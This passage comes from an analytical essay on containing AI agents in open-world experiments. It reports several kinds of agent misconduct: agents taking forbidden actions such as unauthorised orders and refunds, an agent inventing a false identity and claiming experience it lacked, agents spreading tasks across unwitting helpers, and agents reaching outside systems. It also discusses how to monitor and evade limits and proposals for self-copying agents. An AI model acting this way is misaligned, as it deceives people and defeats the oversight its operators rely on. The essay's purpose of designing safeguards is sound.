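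Blocking RentAHuman won't prevent an agent from hiring people, because the agent can still use sites like TaskRabbit. RentAHuman could still make hiring easier, since everyone on it expects to work for an AI. On TaskRabbit, an agent has to either disclose that it is an AI, which may lead to more rejections, or conceal it.

### Whether people act as a check

Needing human help can make an agent safer. If it can do nothing physical without a willing person, that person in effect reviews each physical act. A barista can refuse a bad instruction, and a worker who finds a job suspicious can decline it or tell someone. People also notice problems that an automated filter would miss, such as the danger of putting an egg in a high-speed oven.

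When one person refuses to help, an agent can ask someone else. Suppose 95 out of 100 people would refuse a harmful request. If an agent asks 50 people, and they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one agrees. These figures are invented, but Bengt's search followed the same pattern, with eight rejections before it found somebody. Agents may also get better at persuading people who first refuse, since AI systems have already outperformed professional canvassers at raising donations.

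Reports are more useful than refusals, because one report can be enough to make the experimenter stop the agent. If each of those 50 people had a 2% chance of reporting the request, the experimenter would hear about it 64% of the time. The more people the agent asks, the more likely a report becomes, though it may arrive after somebody has agreed. But people can report a problem only if they know whom to tell. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent run, some job seekers sent their complaints to the agent that was spamming them.

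Helpers may also know too little about an agent's activities to object. One person might receive a parcel, another lend a phone number and a third post a message, each for a sensible reason. None of them would know what the agent was doing with the other two. Roberts could judge whether his members would want to hear about a bowel-health app, but he couldn't see that the same agent was paying testers to inflate the app's user count.

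People who help an agent are therefore a better safeguard when they are permanent shop staff than when they each do it one small favour. Rivera sees Luna's decisions every day and can compare them with last week's, while a stranger who solves one CAPTCHA has only the agent's explanation to go on. The agents that most need watching are likely to prefer the stranger if they have a reason to hide what they are doing.

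### What experimenters owe to helpers

People who help an agent should know that it is an AI before they give it their time or personal details. The shop's job listing left this out, and Luna objected that disclosure would deter good applicants. That objection supports disclosure, because applicants who would have withdrawn had a reason to care. More than 100 people applied to the shop, so telling only those who asked left most of them uninformed.

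The strongest reason for not telling people that an agent is an AI is that they may behave differently if they know, and an experimenter may want to see how the agent copes with people who don't. Researchers who deceive human subjects normally need an ethics board's approval and explain the deception afterwards. A person looking for a job hasn't volunteered for a study. ARC Evals avoided the problem in its phishing tests by having a researcher play the victim.

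The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act have required disclosure of AI interactions since 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Mona had already hired its baristas by then. An agent recruiting staff in Stockholm today would presumably have to tell applicants that it was an AI, whether or not they asked.

Besides knowing that the agent is an AI, helpers need to know who runs it, how to reach that person, and whether the agent is filming them or will publish what they write. Someone who agrees to talk to an AI may not have agreed to appear in its public logs.

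Employees need more protection than people who do a single favour, because they depend on the wages. The workers in San Francisco have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay whatever happens to Luna's balance. Fortune (2026) reports that they also have full legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay. Petersson has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

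An AI agent can't own property or pay damages, so the shop's landlord and employees can only hold Andon Labs legally responsible. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, nevertheless claims that the agent owns the shop's outcomes and that if the shop fails, the failure is its own. By posting an employee's salary, for example, Luna may have exposed Andon Labs to a complaint.

Responsibility is harder to settle when several parties contribute to the harm. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH, asks who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. Mona might have ordered the wrong ingredients, and a barista might have served them anyway. A company is generally liable for what its employees do at work, so the customer would probably have a claim against Andon Labs either way. The baristas still need protection from blame for orders they had little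 power to refuse.

An odd-job worker is in a weaker legal position. If Bengt's worker had fallen off the roof while following Bengt's instructions, he might have counted as self-employed under the site's terms and had to prove that Andon Labs was at fault. He would first have had to find out that the customer on the phone was an AI and who was running it.

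## Ways to keep limits effective as agents improve

An experimenter can limit what an agent gains during a run as well as what it has at the start. The easiest way is to write extra rules into the agent's instructions. Enforcing a rule from outside, through software or a person, takes more work, so it matters how often written rules fail.

### Written rules and enforced rules

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines one way a written rule can fail. When an agent's history no longer fits in the model's context window, its software may replace the history with a summary. The summary can describe the agent's progress well but leave out what the agent must not do.

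The researchers gave five models simulated office and computing tasks, for 1,800 runs in total. Each task had a permitted course of action and a forbidden one, such as deleting emails or placing a binding order. Ying and colleagues varied whether the prompt added urgency, whether the summary left out the prohibitions, and whether the forbidden action was technically possible. They counted a loss of control only if the agent took the forbidden action and it changed something in the simulated world. In the first experiment, which used six kinds of task, each row below covers 300 runs:

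| Prohibitions still in the agent's context | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Urgency mattered less. When the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden action was possible, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

A second experiment used ten new kinds of task, all urgent and all with the forbidden action available. Without the prohibitions, agents took the forbidden action in 62% of runs, ranging from 30% to 92% depending on the model. The rate was 80% for unauthorised orders with suppliers and 48% for unauthorised refunds. With the prohibitions in place, the rate on the same tasks was zero. On four of these tasks, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the prohibitions. The rate was again zero, compared with 87% for a summary that left them out, so shortening the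 history did no harm by itself.

In one task, the operator told the agent to prepare to return a website's software to an earlier version, but not to make the change without the release owner. The agent made the change when the summary mentioned only the goal and the available earlier version, but the same model asked the owner first when the summary included the prohibition.

Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the prohibitions, so their results don't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. Experimenters can prevent such losses by having the software repeat the rules in every prompt. But in about 28 of 300 runs in the first experiment, agents broke rules they could still read. They never took a forbidden action that the software had made impossible. That result was certain in advance, which is the advantage of enforcing a limit from outside. This depends on the software working,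 though. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached outside systems, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges for its own models, so the intended limits were not always in force.

### Six designs

Starting an agent with few resources limits the harm it can do if it has no outside income, can't convert those resources into something the experiment doesn't cap, can do only limited harm with each unit, and causes no effects that last beyond the run. The designs below differ in which of these conditions they help restore and in what the experimenter gives up to use them.

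| Design | Condition it helps restore | What the run can no longer show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings cap, with any surplus swept to the experimenter | No outside income | Whether the agent could live off its earnings | Proposed |
| Approval of new accounts, contracts and hires | No uncapped conversion | What the agent would have done without a reviewer | In use for some emails and app releases, otherwise proposed |
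| Closed list of counterparties | No uncapped conversion, and less harm per unit | Whether the agent can win over strangers | Partly in use |
| Bond or insurance | None | Nothing | Insurance on sale to businesses, bonds at the prototype stage |
| Simulated services | All four, if the simulation stays closed | How real people and companies respond | In use |
| Enlargement in stages | No outside income and no uncapped conversion, if other controls block unapproved growth | What the agent would do with everything at once | Informally in use, formal schemes proposed |

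### Money, accounts and contacts

A program can sweep a surplus by checking the agent's balance and moving everything above the cap to an account the agent can't use. If it checks only once a day, an agent that receives $10,000 can spend it before the next check. It is safer to have customers pay into an account that the agent can see but not draw on, and to give the agent a fixed allowance however much it earns. The AI Village's charity appeals had a similar effect, because the donations went to the charities rather than to the agents.

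This arrangement is cheap, but the experimenter has to handle refunds. It also makes some results harder to interpret, because a business that can't reinvest its profits may stay small even if the agent runs it well. And a sweep doesn't catch non-monetary help, such as a stranger's offer to post on the agent's behalf.

Approving agents' accounts, contracts and hires takes much less work than approving their messages, because there are fewer of them. The GutCheck agent's account with TestFi would have needed one decision, whereas the seven-agent run produced 2,797 emails. Each approval should apply only to a specific action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes a design in which permission to email Alice doesn't cover a different recipient or an altered message. Similarly, a reviewer approving an account could specify the service,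 the price and who may hold the keys.

Software can partly enforce a limit on new accounts by holding sign-up confirmation emails until a person releases them. The experimenter also needs to restrict which websites the agent can use, because otherwise the agent could receive the confirmations through free webmail.

A closed list of whom the agent can pay, write to or hire helps the experimenter keep control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The more open the system, the fewer of the controls the organisation that deployed the agent can apply itself. The report is mainly about agents dealing with other agents, but the same applies when an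 agent deals with people. If everyone on the list has agreed to take part, the experimenter can settle in advance who pays for mistakes and whom to call.

The first Project Vend shop came close to this, since it sold mostly to Anthropic's own staff and bought through Andon Labs. It revealed a lot about bad pricing while involving few strangers. But people who know about an experiment may be unusually helpful. In the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone from Lighthaven, a venue the agents had approached about their event, said it had declined partly because hosting them would have felt "more fake" than an event at a mainstream venue.

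### Bonds and insurance

A bond is money that someone sets aside to pay for any harm an agent causes. It doesn't prevent the harm, but it appeals to researchers because they can run the experiment exactly as before.

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a working version for companies that provide agents:

1. The provider makes a precise promise, such as "the agent will email only people on this list", and deposits money in a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter.
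2. Software records the agent's actions and regularly publishes a short code calculated from the record, so any later change to the record is detectable.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a deposit to discourage false ones.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the published codes, the user wins.
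5. The program pays the user if the verifier confirms the violation. Otherwise the provider keeps the user's deposit.

The promises can cover approved payees, a maximum payment or the number of times an agent may do something, but not matters of judgement, such as whether an email is annoying. Across three benchmarks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. When Hua and colleagues made the agents' software record permissions and other security information in a structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

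Even if every victim filed a claim, a payout would have to be about 1.6 times the harm for the provider's expected payment to match the harm at the lower detection rate. The design also allows only one payout per promise in each session, so an agent that sent 50 forbidden emails in a session would cost its provider no more than one that sent a single email.

The biggest drawback for an open-world experiment is that the money goes to a registered user. The person using an experimental agent is usually the experimenter, while the people it harms may be job seekers who have never heard of the agent. A bond for third-party harm would need a way for strangers to make claims and to learn how to do so. It would also depend on reliable records. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't bypass it.

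*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes escrow, which holds a customer's payment until the work passes an evaluation. This would suit an agent that issues invoices, since someone who paid by mistake would be more likely to recover the money. When an agent handles a customer's funds, the paper also proposes collateral from the provider and optional insurance.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making an agent's sponsor liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and on a stake the agent posts. For experiments, the later stage could work less well than the first. If a $300 stake replaced the experimenter's liability, the experimenter would have little to lose from a $10,000 accident, which is the problem Shavell described.

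Companies already sell insurance for businesses' agents. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of one such insurer, AIUC. Its representative, Kvist, argued that insurance can push companies towards better practices when voluntary commitments are weakening and regulation is hard to get right. An insurer could do the same for experimenters by requiring spending caps or daily log reviews. Without such conditions, an insured experimenter might take less care.

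Insurance may be hard to get, however. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, notes that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner, but that insurers struggle to price the risk because agents behave unpredictably and leave sparse records. A well-run experiment keeps better records than most businesses, but its purpose is often to study unpredictable behaviour. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers are narrowing their cover for AI or refusing to provide it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* says that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for a claim involving AI. Cyber insurance may pay nothing if the policy is written for damage by intruders, because an experimental agent normally causes damage with credentials its experimenter gave it.

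### Simulated services

Replacing real websites and people with simulated ones protects strangers far better than compensating them afterwards. Paras Chopra did this in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, because he thought it irresponsible to let a money-seeking agent act in the real world. His agents had a simulated Linux computer, web search, email and Bitcoin wallet. Each time an agent used one of these tools, another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made up the response. It kept track of earlier responses, so a file that an agent wrote was still there later. Neither model could reach the internet.

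Chopra told each agent to make money "by any means necessary". Every $100 it deposited would buy a million more tokens, and it would "die" if it ran out. One agent believed it had 10,000 tokens left and the other believed it had a million.

The 10,000-token agent gave up on plans that exceeded its budget and repeatedly reminded itself to stay within the law. The million-token agent searched widely, opened an account on a site that pays small Bitcoin rewards and submitted answers for a possible $10 tip. When a work platform asked for its real identity, it made up a name, date of birth, address and phone number. It also claimed experience it didn't have when it applied for a $120 spreadsheet job. Neither agent earned any money.

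The lack of earnings is weak evidence about the real world, because the simulating model decided whether anyone paid. A more lenient simulator might have approved the same answers. The false identity is more informative, but both agents concluded early that they were in a simulation. Chopra suspects this may have made unsafe actions seem acceptable to them. When he added a statement that the environment was real, another agent became more suspicious.

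An experimenter can therefore use simulated services to find worrying behaviour, such as the use of made-up identities, but not to estimate how often it would occur outside the simulation. Bottleneck Labs' planned simulations will have the same weakness if its agents recognise them as simulations.

### Enlargement in stages

Experimenters can also start with low limits and raise them after reviewing the agent's conduct. The AI Village has lengthened its agents' working day, but mainly as it found funding. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a stricter system in which an agent must pass tests before moving to a tier with a higher budget. The tests measure how well the agent follows constraints, resists false information and responds to ethical pressure. Its lowest result determines its tier.

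An agent's scores also fall over time unless it retakes the tests. If scores halve every 90 days, for example, an agent that scores 0.8 drops out of a tier requiring 0.6 after about 37 days. Baxi adds random checks, which become more frequent at higher tiers.

Baxi proves that an agent's economic exposure can't exceed the ceiling for its tier, where exposure means the total penalties written into the agent's contracts. The proof doesn't bound the harm from an unsolicited invoice or a false claim in an email, because neither involves such a contract. The system also admits only tasks that a program can check, which would exclude most open-world evaluations. It is a theoretical design by an independent researcher, and the tests come from his own earlier work.

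Any scheme that raises limits in stages assumes that good conduct at one stage predicts good conduct at the next. In Chopra's experiment, only the agent with the larger budget made up an identity. This is a slight reason to doubt the assumption, but each agent was run only once, so the difference may have been chance. A larger budget also gives an agent time to reach the sign-up forms where it might lie, so a short first stage may not test its honesty at all.

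### Should agents have more freedom?

In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests loosening some of these limits. Agents could receive tips from viewers or customers and spend the money without asking permission, on computing and perhaps on paying people. He also wants agents to be able to rewrite their own software and start copies of themselves, with some eventually running on their own hardware. He imagines a future in which donations exceed the project's base funding, and the Village later buys its own servers and has three paid human employees.

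Kokotajlo is optimistic about the accounts because "everything is recorded by default", so agents would struggle to misbehave unnoticed, although he accepts that people might trick the agents. Willison could reconstruct the email to Rob Pike from records, but they didn't stop the agent from sending it. Public records can also expose an account. One of the Village's organisers mentions in the comments that Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before, and Twitter banned it. The same mistake with a bank login could have let a stranger empty the account. The proposal would be much easier to defend if a bank enforced a low cap and the agent never saw the login, but Kokotajlo leaves such details open.

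Some commenters worry more about the project's influence. Kokotajlo shares one commenter's fear of careless imitators but is "taking a leap of faith in humanity". He hopes that a public that understands AI better will push for more caution, and he asks whether his critics would want to suppress information about what AI can do. His case is helped by the fact that imitators already have the tools. According to Li, OpenClaw had passed 260,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub by March 2026. The commenter could reply that a famous success gives people a reason to use these tools.

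Other critics think AI developers would use the Village as a target for improving their models. One points to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that he credits with setting off the past decade's progress. Kokotajlo replies that the same objection would apply to METR and almost any serious evaluator. His critics answer that publishing a finding is different from giving companies a test they can repeatedly run and train against. One of them would at least deny AI companies direct access to such tests. The present Village is a poor target because its goals keep changing and it produces no single score. A larger version with standard tasks would be a better target, so the objection will be stronger if the project expands as Kokotajlo hopes.

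Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject the last steps of his plan. They argue that risks to people increase as people give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and they think semi-autonomous systems balance risk and benefit better. One of their examples is an agent that can drain the bank account it uses for shopping. They also describe a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

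Researchers need to study autonomous agents to learn how they fail, and an agent with a $5 prepaid card can't drain a larger account. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this argument, since they call for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits, and a small experiment can test both. Their definition of full autonomy leaves some room for disagreement, because most of the agents in these experiments already write and run code. If "beyond predefined constraints" is the important part, an agent under an enforced cap is only semi-autonomous. Their main disagreement with Kokotajlo is then over agents with their own hardware, where nobody may be able to enforce a cap or shut the agent down. His best defence is that the public should see such agents in an open project before companies build them privately. That supports a brief demonstration, but only on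 hardware that the experimenter can still switch off.

### Signs that a run has outgrown its limits

An experimenter could decide before a run which events will pause it. The following signs are proposals, and the exact thresholds are a matter of judgement:

- Income exceeds the full running cost, including inference, for two weeks. For an agent that costs $15 a day, this means more than $210.
- A single payment or gift is larger than the agent's starting amount.
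- The experimenter finds an account, key, contract or helper that nobody approved. One is enough, because there may be others.
- The agent contacts strangers through a channel that isn't on the experimenter's list, or a stranger complains.
- Reviewers fall more than a day behind with the logs.
- A trial shutdown leaves something running. To check, the experimenter could stop the agent for a day each month and look for payments, messages or scheduled jobs that continue without it.
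- The experimenter switches to a new model. Baxi's system cancels an agent's certification after any such change, since the earlier tests were of a different model.

Software or a person outside the agent should pause it, freeze its cards and revoke its keys. Someone who doesn't depend on the results could then decide whether to resume.

An experimenter needs several warning signs because each misses some problems. The income test would have flagged Project Vend's shop once it became profitable, even if nothing was wrong. It would have missed the Qwen agent, but a rule about unlisted channels could have paused that agent at its first invoice.
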